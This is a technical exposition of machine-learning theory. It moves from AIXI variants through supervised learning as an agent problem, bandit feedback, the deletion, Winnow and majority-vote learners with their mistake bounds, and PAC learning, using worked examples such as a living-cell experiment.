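*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relates the value that counts every reward to the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to one. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, a program can approximate this value from below, which is a stronger property than limit-computability. This does not directly improve the result for near-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit-computability.

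### AIXItl and Monte-Carlo AIXI

A limit-computable agent is still unusable in practice, because it may take any amount of time to settle on its next action. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that compute each action in at most t steps, and it uses a formal proof system to check that a program does not overestimate its expected reward. Hutter shows that AIXItl is more intelligent, by his own ordering of agents, than any other agent within the same limits. This result does not cover larger or slower agents, and AIXItl can miss a good program if it finds no proof for it.

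AIXItl is computable but impractical, because choosing each action takes time on the order of t · 2^l. If l is 100 and each program runs for a microsecond, a single action takes about 4 × 10^16 years.

Monte-Carlo AIXI, which Veness and colleagues developed, runs on an ordinary computer but gives up more of the theory. It replaces the universal mixture with a mixture of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones, so it cannot learn a rule that depends on anything older. It also samples possible futures instead of examining them all, mostly following actions that did well in earlier samples, and averages their rewards. More samples bring the result closer to that of a full search, but with too few the agent can overlook a rare disaster, such as the one reply that loses a game.

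## Supervised learning: how the true class reaches the agent

In supervised learning, an agent learns to classify objects and finds out the correct classes of at least some of them. An email filter, for example, improves as its user moves wrongly sorted messages. Supervised learning fits the model's exchange of percepts and actions without any change. The observation o_t is the object, the action a_t is the class the agent guesses, and the true class c_t is part of the environment's state. The environment can evaluate a guess only after the agent makes it, so the feedback on a_t arrives in the next percept, x_{t+1}, together with the next object.

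Železný considers two classes, 0 and 1, and lets the agent choose between the same two numbers. The reward is

r_{t+1} = 0 if a_t = c_t, and −1 otherwise.

The total reward is then minus the number of errors. The first reward, r_1, comes before any guess and has no meaning. A 2021 course page from CVUT, the Czech Technical University in Prague, defines classification more broadly, as any task with a finite set of decisions and immediate rewards. Chess with a single reward at the end of the game would not qualify, because that reward depends on all the moves together.

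Železný also assumes that an object determines its class, so the same object always belongs to the same class. He calls the set of objects in class 1 the concept. The agent sees everything that determines the class but does not know the rule that connects the two. In many real tasks, the object does not determine the class. Dunjko and Briegel (2017), in *Machine learning & artificial intelligence in the quantum domain*, give the example of predicting diabetes from a DNA sequence. Diabetes also depends on a person's surroundings, so two people with the same sequence may belong to different classes. The same mapping works for such tasks, but even an agent that knew all the probabilities would sometimes guess wrong.

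### Eight trials with a living cell

Železný illustrates the mapping with an artificial scientist that studies two proteins in a living cell. The scientist suspects that one or both proteins make the cell kill itself. In each trial it observes four digits, o_t, which record in order whether protein 1 is present, whether it is active, and the same for protein 2. It guesses whether the cell will die (1) or survive (0).

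| t | Protein 1 | Protein 2 | o_t | True class c_t | Guess a_t | Reward r_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent | absent | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | absent | inactive | 0010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | inactive | absent | 1000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | active | absent | 1100 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | inactive | active | 1011 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | active | inactive | 1110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | active | absent | 1100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
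| 8 | inactive | active | 1011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent does not see the column of true classes. Each reward is for the guess in the row above it, so the −1s in rows 3, 4 and 5 are for the agent's three errors in trials 2, 3 and 4.

In trial 1 the cell contains neither protein. The agent guesses that the cell will survive, and the 0 in row 2 shows that the guess was correct. In trial 2 protein 2 is present but inactive, and the agent guesses death. The cell survives, so the next percept contains a −1 and a new cell, in which protein 1 is present but inactive. The agent again wrongly guesses death.

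The cell in trial 4 differs from the one in trial 3 only in that protein 1 is active. The agent guesses survival, but the cell dies. The agent can conclude from these two trials that protein 1's activity matters, at least when protein 2 is absent. In trial 5, protein 1 is inactive and protein 2 is active, and the agent correctly guesses survival. In trial 6, protein 1 is active and protein 2 is inactive, and the agent correctly guesses death. Trials 7 and 8 repeat the objects from trials 4 and 5. The agent classifies both correctly, though feedback on trial 8 will not arrive until percept 9.

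The true rule is that the cell dies if and only if protein 1 is present and active, but the eight trials do not prove this. Each protein can be absent, present but inactive, or present and active, so there are nine possible objects, and the agent has seen six. It has never seen a cell with both proteins active, so the rule "protein 1 is active and protein 2 is not" also fits the trials. Each of the three unseen objects could belong to either class, so 2³ = 8 rules fit the trials. The agent's hard and soft bias determine which one it adopts.

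An older version of Železný's table puts each reward beside the guess it applies to. In its fourth trial, the cell dies although protein 1 is inactive, which contradicts the rule.

### Ways to reveal the class

The environment can include the true class in the next observation, so that o_{t+1} consists of the next object and c_t. A weather forecaster, for example, knows whether it rained today before she forecasts tomorrow's weather. The reward then adds no information about the class, but it still defines the agent's goal. Dunjko and Briegel point out that the match or mismatch between guess and class can serve as the reward, which makes this kind of learning a restricted case of reinforcement learning.

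Alternatively, the environment can mix labelled examples with queries. A program that identifies birds might receive "this picture shows a robin" at one step and "what does this picture show?" at the next. Its action matters only when it receives a query, and the environment never has to reveal the answers. Hutter uses this arrangement to study how AIXI could learn from examples. In a variant called active learning, the agent can ask for the class of an object it chooses, so its actions affect what it learns, unlike when the environment chooses the examples.

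In the cell experiment, the environment never states the class, but the agent can deduce it from the reward. Železný gives the formula

c_t = |a_t + r_{t+1}|.

| Guess a_t | Reward r_{t+1} | a_t + r_{t+1} | True class c_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is correct in all four cases. With only two classes, if the guess is wrong, the true class must be the other one, as in the earlier example of predicting bits.

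The formula works only if the agent finds out whether its guess was right, whichever class it guesses. A bank that approves a loan finds out whether the customer repays it. If the bank refuses, it gets a reward of 0 whether or not the customer would have repaid, so it cannot deduce the customer's class even though there are only two.

With ten classes, a −1 no longer identifies the true class. If the agent guesses that a handwritten digit is a 3 and receives a −1, nine possibilities remain. Suppose the agent sees the same image repeatedly and the ten digits are equally probable at first. An agent that learns only whether each guess was right makes 4.5 errors on average before it finds the answer, and up to nine. If it learns the true class after each guess, it makes at most one error.

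Hutter describes the general case, in which one of N actions is always right and the others are always wrong. Whatever order an agent tries them in, the right one may come last, after N − 1 errors. Specifying one action out of a million takes only about 20 bits, so even a simple environment of this kind can cause 999,999 errors. In sequence prediction, where the agent sees each correct symbol, the limit on errors is roughly proportional to the environment's complexity.

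A reward that takes more than two values can reveal more about the true class. Suppose the reward is minus the distance between the guessed digit and the true one. If the agent guesses 0 and receives −7, the digit must be 7. If it guesses 5 and receives −2, the digit could be 3 or 7. Guessing 0 always reveals the class, but when all ten digits are equally probable, its average reward is −4.5, compared with −2.5 for guessing 5.

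### Why full feedback removes the need to explore

Under full feedback, the agent learns the true class after every guess, either directly or by deduction. Under reward-only feedback, it learns only how good its guess was. With two classes and rewards of 0 or −1, the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

Suppose the agent has full feedback, and its guesses do not influence which objects come next or what their classes are. Its guess a_t then affects the reward r_{t+1}, but not what it sees or learns next. As the planning rule showed, maximizing the next reward is enough in such cases. The expected reward for guessing class a is

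P(c_t = a | history, o_t) − 1,

which is highest for the most probable class. If the agent gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their expected rewards are −0.5, −0.7 and −0.8. It should guess the first class whether this is its last trial or a million are still to come.

If some errors are worse than others, the agent should choose the guess with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most probable class. Suppose a mushroom is edible with probability 0.9. The loss is 100 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 for calling an edible one poisonous. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for guessing "edible" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for guessing "poisonous", so the agent should guess "poisonous". It still doesn't need to explore, as long as it learns the true class whichever guess it makes.

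The cell experiment is passive in Hutter's sense because the scientist's guess doesn't affect whether the cell lives or dies. A computerized exam is not passive if it sets a harder question after each right answer. A pupil who wants as many right answers as possible might do best by deliberately missing some early questions, even if the computer always shows the correct answer. Železný's model of online learning also allows the next object to depend on the last guess, so the argument against exploring requires passivity as an extra assumption.

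The agent must also know that the environment is passive, since otherwise a less probable guess could help it find out.

### Exploring under reward-only feedback

*The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) gives a practical example of reward-only feedback. A program labels an image, and a human rater says whether the label is correct. This is usually easier for the rater than choosing the right label from a list of thousands. Researchers call this kind of feedback bandit feedback, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays, not what the others would have paid.

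Under this kind of feedback, the most probable class is not always the best guess. Suppose a clerk has to guess the destinations of two parcels. The first is going to Paris with probability 0.4, Rome with probability 0.3 or Oslo with probability 0.3. The clerk knows that the second is going to Rome if the first is, and otherwise to Oslo. The table gives the expected total number of right guesses for both parcels.

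| First guess | If the clerk then learns the destination | If the clerk learns only right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Rome | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Oslo | 1.3 | 1.0 |

If the clerk learns the first parcel's destination whatever the guess, Paris is the best guess. If the clerk learns only whether the guess was right, Rome is better. Once the clerk knows whether Rome was right, the second parcel's destination is certain, but if Paris is wrong, Rome and Oslo are equally probable for both parcels. Guessing Rome instead of Paris loses 0.1 on the first parcel and gains 0.3 on the second.

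An agent that never explores can permanently miss the best guess. Suppose all the objects look alike, and each belongs to class A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 or C with probability 0.1. The agent guesses each class once and from then on always chooses the guess with the best average reward. With probability 0.23, the guess of A fails and at least one of the other two succeeds. The agent will then never guess A again, because its average reward for A stays at −1 and any guess that has succeeded has a higher average. Under full feedback, it could count how often each class occurred and would eventually notice that A was the most common.

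Železný describes a simple remedy in which the agent chooses at random with a small probability ε and otherwise chooses the action with the best average. Random choices reduce reward once the averages are accurate, so the agent can lower ε over time.

*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) gives an upper bound on how many extra errors reward-only feedback can cause. If one of the agent's hypotheses is always right, the bound is 8 · n · log n times as many errors as under full feedback, where n is the number of classes. For ten classes this factor is about 184, using natural logarithms. The actual factor can be much lower. For two classes the formula gives about 11, but the true factor is 1 because both kinds of feedback reveal the class.

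*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) traces the first limit of this form, for deterministic learners, to a 1999 paper. Later work improved the constant and found hypothesis classes for which the improved limit is almost exact. The 2024 paper proves a similar result for learners that make random choices, so randomizing does not avoid the extra mistakes in the worst case.

Daniely and Halbertal find that the factor grows roughly with the square root of n if no hypothesis is always right. But *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* notes that the argument that the factor must be this large relies on objects that can have many correct labels. The argument therefore does not settle the ordinary case, in which each object has only one.

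### Why the agent keeps the last object and a hypothesis

Železný's agent keeps the pair (o_t, h_t) as its state. An example from his slides shows why the agent needs both. Each object has two features, p1 and p2, and belongs to class 1 only if both are 1. The agent's hypothesis is a logical formula, and the agent guesses class 1 if the formula is true of the object.

| t | Object o_t | Reward r_t | Formula h_t | Guess a_t | True class c_t |
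|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | none | not p1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | p1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | p1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 01 | −1 | p1 and p2 | 0 | 0 |

When percept 4 arrives, the agent's state consists of the object 10 and the formula "p1". The percept contains the new object 01 and a reward of −1. The agent applies "p1" to the stored object and finds that its last guess was 1. Since |1 − 1| = 0, the object 10 belongs to class 0. The agent changes its formula to "p1 and p2", which is false for 10, and replaces the stored object with 01. It then applies the new formula to 01 and guesses 0.

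If the agent had kept only its formula, "p1", the only object available would have been 01. The formula gives 0 for 01, so an agent that applied the −1 to 01 would have wrongly concluded that 01 belongs to class 1. If the agent had kept only the object it had classified, it could not have worked out what it had guessed and would have had no formula to revise.

The agent also needs to remember the last object if the next observation contains c_t itself, because the class arrives one step after its object. It doesn't need to if each labelled example contains both the object and its class. If verdicts arrived ten steps late, the agent would have to remember its last ten objects and guesses.

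Železný also considers an agent that stores recent objects with their classes instead of forming a rule. It gives each new object the class of the stored object that differs from it in the fewest features. It records this guess as the new object's class and corrects it if the reward shows that it was wrong. Dunjko and Briegel call this approach lazy learning, in contrast to eager learning, which turns the examples into a rule.

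In the cell experiment, a lazy agent with enough memory and a first guess of 0 would make only one error, in trial 4, compared with three for Železný's scientist. But it would have no good answer for a cell with both proteins active, because the object 1111 is one feature away from 1110, which dies, and one feature away from 1011, which survives. An agent with the rule "protein 1 is active" would correctly guess death. Železný thinks merely memorizing objects hardly deserves to be called learning.

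### Online and batch learning

In online learning, the agent guesses and updates its hypothesis at every step, and every error counts. The environment may send objects in any order, including one that causes as many errors as possible.

In batch learning, the agent stops learning after step K. (K is a step number here, not Kolmogorov complexity.) It updates its state for the last time when percept x_K arrives, then keeps the same hypothesis and ignores all further rewards:

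a_t = π(h_K, o_t) for all t ≥ K.

Percept x_K belongs partly to the training phase and partly to the test phase, because its reward r_K is for the last training guess and its object o_K is the first test object. The agent therefore has K − 1 labelled examples to learn from. In the cell experiment with K = 8, trials 1 to 7 would be for training and trial 8 would be the first test. Dunjko and Briegel add an application phase, in which people use the classifier after it has passed its tests. The agent behaves the same way in the test and application phases because it no longer uses the rewards.

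Only the test rewards count in batch learning, so an agent can make guesses in training that would be foolish online. Železný describes an agent that guesses 0 for every training object and reads off the true class as c_t = −r_{t+1}. Online, these guesses would count as errors for every object of class 1. With ten classes and reward-only feedback, an agent that always guessed 0 would learn only whether each object belonged to class 0. It would have to vary its guesses, but it could explore freely until step K.

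Suppose now that the environment draws each object independently from the same distribution. During training, the rewards are not independent draws from one distribution, because they depend on the agent's changing hypothesis. Železný remarks that if they were, the agent would never improve. After step K the hypothesis is fixed, so each test reward depends only on the object the agent has just classified. The test rewards are then independent and have the same distribution:

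P(r_{t+1} = −1 | h_K) = Σ over o of P(o) · [π(h_K, o) ≠ c(o)],

where the bracket is 1 if the hypothesis misclassifies o and 0 otherwise. This probability is the error of h_K, and the expected test reward is minus the error. Maximizing the expected reward therefore means finding the hypothesis with the lowest error, and nobody has to choose a horizon or a discount factor.

For example, suppose the nine possible cells are equally likely, and the agent has the rule "the cell dies if protein 1 is present" when it stops learning. This rule is wrong for the three cells in which protein 1 is inactive, so each test guess is wrong with probability 1/3, whatever happened in earlier tests.

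The test rewards are independent only given the hypothesis the agent has learned. Suppose an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to have learned this rule or the true one. For this observer, the probability that the first test guess is wrong is 1/6. If it is wrong, the agent must have learned the false rule, so the probability of an error on the second test rises to 1/3.

A limit on the number of online errors does not by itself limit the test error, because some of those errors may come after step K, when the agent can no longer correct its hypothesis. For example, if no training cell contained protein 1, an agent with the rule "no cell ever dies" would make no errors in training but would misclassify every test cell in which protein 1 was active. Such a mismatch is unlikely when there are many examples and all the objects are drawn independently from one distribution, but it remains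 possible, so guarantees for batch learning hold only with a certain probability.

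## Three classification learners and their guarantees

After an error, the classification agent revises its hypothesis in one of several ways. Three of them have a mistake bound, which limits the total number of errors the agent can make, however long it runs and whatever order the objects arrive in.

In all three cases, an object is a list of n yes-or-no features, p1 to pn, and belongs to one of two classes. The agent can therefore deduce the true class after each guess. A literal is a feature or its negation, such as p2 or ¬p2 ("not p2"). A conjunction joins literals with "and" (∧), and a disjunction joins them with "or" (∨). In the cell experiment, p1 and p2 stand for "protein 1 is present" and "protein 1 is active", and p3 and p4 stand for the same facts about protein 2. The true rule for cell death is p1 ∧ p2.

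The bounds assume that some rule in the agent's hypothesis class is right about every object, and that the feedback is never wrong.

### Deleting literals

The first learner starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, which is never true because it contains both p1 and ¬p1. The learner guesses class 1 if its conjunction is true of the object and class 0 otherwise, so at first it always guesses 0. After a wrong guess, it deletes every literal that is false of the misjudged object. Železný calls this learner the generalizing agent, because each deletion leaves a conjunction that is true of more objects.

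Suppose the correct rule is a conjunction. All its literals are true of every object in class 1, so an error on such an object never deletes any of them. As long as the learner still has all these literals, it also classifies every object in class 0 correctly, because at least one of them is false of that object and makes the learner's conjunction false. The learner therefore errs only on objects in class 1. Each error deletes at least one literal, because the conjunction was false and so contained a false literal. The learner starts with 2n literals, so it makes at most 2n mistakes.

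Lecture notes from the University of Oxford improve this bound to n + 1 mistakes. The first mistake deletes exactly n literals, one from each pair such as p1 and ¬p1, which leaves n for later mistakes to delete. In a lecture at the Czech Technical University, the learner starts from the first object in class 1 instead of guessing its class, which avoids one more mistake.

The learner can actually make n + 1 mistakes. Suppose there are four features, every object belongs to class 1, and the objects arrive in the order 1111, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110. The first mistake leaves p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p3 ∧ p4, and each of the next four mistakes deletes one literal.

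Other learners can't do much better. Whatever a deterministic learner guesses for the last four objects, some conjunction makes all four guesses wrong. The conjunction contains p1 if 0111 has to be in class 0 and omits p1 if 0111 has to be in class 1. The other three objects determine the other three features in the same way. Železný states the general result in terms of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of objects that the hypothesis class can divide into two classes in every possible way. No learner can have a mistake bound below the VC dimension of the hypothesis class it has to learn.

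### The cell experiment again

The table shows what the deletion learner does in the eight trials with the living cell.

| t | Object o_t | Conjunction | Guess a_t | True class c_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | all eight literals | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0010 | all eight literals | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1000 | all eight literals | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1100 | all eight literals | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1011 | p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p3 ∧ ¬p4 | 0 | 0 |
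| 6 | 1110 | p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p3 ∧ ¬p4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1100 | p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1011 | p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p4 | 0 | 0 |

The learner makes two mistakes, in trials 4 and 6. After the first, it keeps only the literals true of 1100. In trial 6 a cell dies although protein 2 is present, so the learner deletes ¬p3.

The learner ends with p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p4, which gives the right class for all eight objects but isn't the true rule. It still predicts that a cell will survive if both proteins are active, and it will keep ¬p4 until it sees such a cell die, which could happen in trial 9 or trial 9,000. Until then, all its predictions are correct, so a long run of correct predictions doesn't show that it has found the true rule.

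A mistake bound does not limit how late the mistakes can come, as *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) also notes. On one slide, Železný claims that with five features the conjunction is already correct at step 11, because the learner makes at most ten mistakes. This does not follow, because some of those mistakes may come after step 10.

### Richer rules from the same learner

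The deletion learner can also learn a disjunction. The rule "protein 1 or protein 2 is active" is false exactly when ¬p1 ∧ ¬p2 is true, so the learner can swap the two classes and learn that conjunction.

The learner can handle rules that mix "and" with "or" by treating short disjunctions as single literals. With four features there are 32 disjunctions of one or two literals, leaving out those that are always true, such as p1 ∨ ¬p1. The learner starts with all 32 joined by "and", and after each mistake it deletes the ones that are false of the object. It can learn a rule such as p1 ∧ (p2 ∨ p4) with at most 32 mistakes. With n features, the number of disjunctions of at most s literals grows roughly as n^s, so this is practical only for small s.

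### Winnow

An email filter may check for thousands of words, only a few of which matter. The deletion learner can make a mistake for each irrelevant word. Littlestone designed Winnow for this situation. It learns disjunctions of unnegated features, such as "the message contains 'prize' or 'casino'".

Winnow gives each feature a starting weight of 1. To classify an object, it adds up the weights of the object's features and guesses class 1 if the total is more than n/2. If it misses an object in class 1, it doubles the weights of that object's features. If it wrongly puts an object in class 1, it sets those weights to 0. After a correct guess, it changes nothing.

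Suppose the filter checks for eight words, so the total has to exceed 4, and a message is spam (class 1) if it contains "prize" or "casino".

| Words in the message | Total | Guess | True class | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize, hello | 2 | 0 | 1 | prize 2, hello 2 |
| hello, meeting, invoice, lunch | 5 | 1 | 0 | all four 0 |
| prize, report | 3 | 0 | 1 | prize 4, report 2 |
| prize, lunch | 4 | 0 | 1 | prize 8, lunch 0 |

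After four mistakes, the weight of "prize" is enough on its own to identify a message as spam. "Casino" still has weight 1, so the filter may miss up to three messages that contain it before that weight also reaches 8.

If the correct disjunction has s features, Winnow makes at most

2 + 2s · log₂ n

mistakes. To prove this, Littlestone counts doublings and eliminations separately. An object in class 1 has at least one relevant feature, so every missed object doubles at least one relevant weight. Eliminations never touch the relevant weights, because an object in class 0 has none of the relevant features. Winnow doubles a weight only when the object's total is at most n/2, so no weight ever exceeds n. A relevant weight that starts at 1 can therefore double at most log₂ n times, which allows at most s · log₂ n doubling steps.

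The sum of all the weights limits the number of eliminations. It starts at n, rises by at most n/2 in a doubling step and falls by more than n/2 in an elimination. Since it can't become negative, there are at most two more eliminations than doubling steps. Adding the limits on doubling steps and eliminations gives the bound.

With 1,000 features of which three matter, Winnow makes at most 61 mistakes. The deletion learner's bound is 1,001, or 1,000 if negated features are ruled out in advance, according to lecture notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. If the total rises to a million features, Winnow's bound rises only to 121. This advantage depends on few features being relevant. With 1,000 features, Winnow's bound exceeds the deletion learner's once more than 50 matter.

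Littlestone contrasts Winnow with the perceptron, an older learner that also compares a weighted sum with a threshold but adjusts its weights by adding and subtracting. In experiments he cites, one version of the perceptron made mistakes in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. Winnow multiplies its weights instead, so a relevant weight can reach 512 in nine steps.

If some features in the disjunction may be negated, Winnow needs one extra mistake. The learner guesses class 1 until it is wrong. The misjudged object is in class 0, so every literal of the correct disjunction is false for it. From then on, the learner describes each new object by the features in which it differs from the misjudged object. In this description, the correct rule is a disjunction without negations, which Winnow can learn.

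### Majority vote

The third learner, the majority vote described earlier, works with any finite hypothesis class H. Every mistake at least halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so the learner makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class.

After each guess, the true class determines which hypotheses remain:

- if c_{t−1} = 1, keep the hypotheses that are true of o_{t−1};
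- if c_{t−1} = 0, keep the hypotheses that are false of o_{t−1}.

Formula 75 in Železný's course text mistakenly gives class 1 as the condition in both cases. His later slides have the correct version.

To apply the bound to conjunctions over four features, we need to count them. Each feature can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent, which gives 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions. Contradictory conjunctions are never true, so together they add just one more rule. With |H| = 82, the bound is 6 mistakes. Železný also gives a count of 2^(2n), or 256 for four features, which counts each contradictory conjunction separately. That raises the bound to 8 and gives the rule "no cell ever dies" 175 votes instead of one.

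In the cell experiment, each object satisfies only 16 of the 82 conjunctions, so the vote begins strongly in favour of survival. The first three trials reduce the number of conjunctions to 50. In trial 4, only eight of these predict death, and the learner makes its first mistake. It keeps those eight. In trial 6 they split four against four, and if the learner guesses 0 in a tie, it makes its second mistake. It then has four conjunctions left:

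p2, p1 ∧ p2, p2 ∧ ¬p4, and p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p4.

The deletion learner makes its mistakes in the same trials but keeps only the last and most restrictive of these four rules. A protein has to be present to be active, so for real cells the first two rules are equivalent, and so are the last two. The voting learner therefore has two different rules left, which disagree only about a cell with both proteins active. The vote on that cell is tied, so the voting learner, unlike the deletion learner, has a record of what the trials left undecided. Without the restriction to conjunctions, eight rules would fit the same trials.

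Keeping this record can take a lot of computing resources. The table compares the three learners when the correct rule is a disjunction of at most three of 1,000 unnegated features. The deletion learner swaps the classes, as described above.

| Learner | Most mistakes | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1,000 | One list of at most 1,000 features |
| Winnow | 61 | 1,000 weights |
| Majority vote | 27 | Which of about 167 million rules remain |

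Littlestone proves that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 24 mistakes here, so the majority vote is close to the best possible. But it has to check up to 167 million rules for every object, and its designer has to know in advance that at most three features matter. If the designer has to allow for any number of relevant features, there are 2^1000 rules and the bound on mistakes rises to 1,000. Winnow can be used without knowing how many features matter.

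The bound log₂ |H| can also be far too high. Suppose H has one hypothesis for every possible object, and each puts only that object in class 1. With 20 features the bound is 20, but the learner makes at most one mistake, because almost every hypothesis predicts class 0 until the object in class 1 appears, and that object identifies the rule.

Majority vote isn't always the best strategy. Littlestone constructs a class of nine hypotheses for which majority vote can make three mistakes, while another learner never makes more than two. After a mistake, only the hypotheses that voted against the guess remain. The better learner therefore compares how many more mistakes each side of the vote could cause, and guesses with the side that could cause more. The number of votes on a side only roughly indicates how many mistakes it could cause.

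### Probably approximately correct learning

In batch learning, the goal is a final hypothesis with a low error, and a guarantee can hold only with a certain probability. Leslie Valiant introduced a suitable criterion in 1984. It uses an acceptable error ε and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding that error. A learner is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if its final hypothesis has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution of objects and every correct rule in the class. The number of training examples may grow only as a polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

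A consistent learner meets this criterion if its hypothesis class is not too large. It stores all the training examples and then picks any hypothesis that classifies every one of them correctly. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is more than ε. A given bad hypothesis classifies one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it classifies m independent examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them passes is at most

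|H| · e^(−εm).

This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ).

For conjunctions over four features, with an acceptable error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives 10 · ln(82/0.05), or about 74.02, so 75 labelled examples are enough. Reducing the acceptable error to 0.05 raises this number to 149, but reducing the failure probability to 0.005 instead raises it only to 98.

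The deletion learner is also consistent with all its training examples, so 75 examples are again enough. Železný first derives a separate bound for this learner by adding up the probabilities that each wrong literal remains, which gives 407 examples for the same numbers. He attributes the difference to a loose step in the proof, where the sum counts an object several times if it contradicts several literals.

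Suppose 2% of the cells in the laboratory have both proteins active. The rule p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p4 then has an error of 0.02, which is acceptable by this standard. The learner has a 22% chance of seeing no such cell among its 75 examples, and it may never find the true rule. If 20% of the cells have both proteins active, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 20 million. The guarantee no longer applies if the laboratory trains the learner on one kind of tissue and tests it on another.

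Since the formula contains the logarithm of |H|, the class can be very large. The class of all conjunctions over 1,000 features requires about 11,000 examples. But if H contains every possible rule for ten features, the formula requires more than 7,000 examples, although there are only 1,024 different objects.

### Finding a consistent rule

The formula covers the number of examples but not the time needed to find a hypothesis that fits them. Železný illustrates this with rules that join three conjunctions by "or". Finding such a rule to fit a given set of examples is at least as hard as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. No known method solves every case of the colouring problem quickly.

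A learner can avoid the difficulty by using a larger class, the conjunctions of disjunctions with at most three literals each. Every rule of the original kind is equivalent to one of these. For example, (p1 ∧ p2) ∨ (p2 ∧ p3) is equivalent to p2 ∧ (p1 ∨ p3). The deletion learner finds a rule in the larger class quickly, but the result may not convert back into three conjunctions. The larger class also needs more examples. With ten features, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives 360 examples for the original class and about 8,000 for the larger one.

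### From mistake bounds to batch guarantees

A learner with a mistake bound can also serve as a batch learner. Suppose it changes its hypothesis only after a mistake, as the deletion learner and Winnow do, and makes at most M mistakes. It runs on random training examples until one hypothesis has classified q of them correctly in a row, then stops and keeps that hypothesis.

This takes at most M · q examples. Each hypothesis that fails before making q correct guesses uses at most q examples, including the one it gets wrong. After M mistakes, the learner's hypothesis is right about every object, since otherwise the learner could make an (M + 1)th mistake.

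A bad hypothesis gets q random examples right with probability at most e^(−εq). Železný sets this equal to δ, which gives q = (1/ε) · ln(1/δ). That would be correct if there were only one hypothesis to test. But the learner may test up to M imperfect hypotheses and keeps the first that passes, so each of them has a chance to pass by luck. The combined probability is at most M · e^(−εq), and the correct number is

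q = (1/ε) · ln(M/δ).

For the deletion learner with four features, M is 5. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Železný's formula gives q = 30, and the probability of keeping a bad hypothesis could be almost 20% instead of the intended 5%. The corrected formula gives q = 47, or at most 235 examples in total. Since M · q remains polynomial, his conclusion still holds, and every class that such a learner can learn with a polynomial number of mistakes is also PAC-learnable.

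By the direct calculation, a consistent learner needs only 75 examples, so the conversion uses more examples than necessary in this case. The conversion is more useful for Winnow, which never has to search for a consistent hypothesis. When three of 1,000 features matter, Winnow needs at most 4,392 examples.

The reverse conversion is not always possible. Suppose a learner has to find the temperature above which a seedling dies. An adversarial environment can always choose a temperature halfway between the highest known safe one and the lowest known deadly one, then return the outcome the learner didn't predict. Littlestone shows that with 2^n possible thresholds, any deterministic learner can be forced to make n mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, the mistakes can continue forever. Random temperatures are much easier to learn from because they rarely fall into the narrow gap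 that is still uncertain. The VC dimension of this class is 1, since no threshold makes a seedling die at one temperature and survive at a higher one. Using a PAC formula with the VC dimension in place of ln |H| gives 562 examples for the same ε and δ, even though there are infinitely many thresholds.

### Wrong feedback and rules outside the class

A single false report can make the deletion learner repeat a mistake forever. Suppose it has reached p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p4 when someone records that a cell of type 0010 died, although it survived. The learner deletes p1 and p2, which leaves ¬p4, so it now predicts death for every cell in which protein 2 is inactive or absent. When a cell of type 0000 survives, the learner has nothing to delete, because ¬p4 is true of that cell.

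The same happens if the true rule isn't a conjunction. If a cell dies when exactly one of the two proteins is active, the objects 1100 and 0011 together remove every literal, and the learner predicts death for all cells from then on. The CUHK version stops and reports failure the first time it wrongly guesses class 1, an error that can't happen if the assumptions hold.

Agents that choose actions face a similar difficulty. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that expects each observation to depend only on its latest action and on chance. One of its two actions is always better. The agent takes the worse action as long as the observations alternate strictly between two values, then switches permanently to the better one. In every environment the agent considers possible, the alternation is likely to end soon, so it loses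 very little. If the observations alternate forever, it always takes the worse action. This does not violate the guarantee, because such an environment is outside the agent's hypothesis class.

The original Winnow can't recover from wrong feedback either, because a weight of 0 stays at 0 however often the learner doubles it. Littlestone's second version divides weights instead of setting them to 0, and it can also learn rules such as "at least two of these five features are present". Its mistake bound is higher even without errors in the feedback, at 313 instead of 61 for three relevant features out of 1,000. Littlestone returned to the problem of errors in the features themselves in *Redundant Noisy Attributes, Attribute Errors, and Linear-Threshold Learning Using Winnow* (1991).

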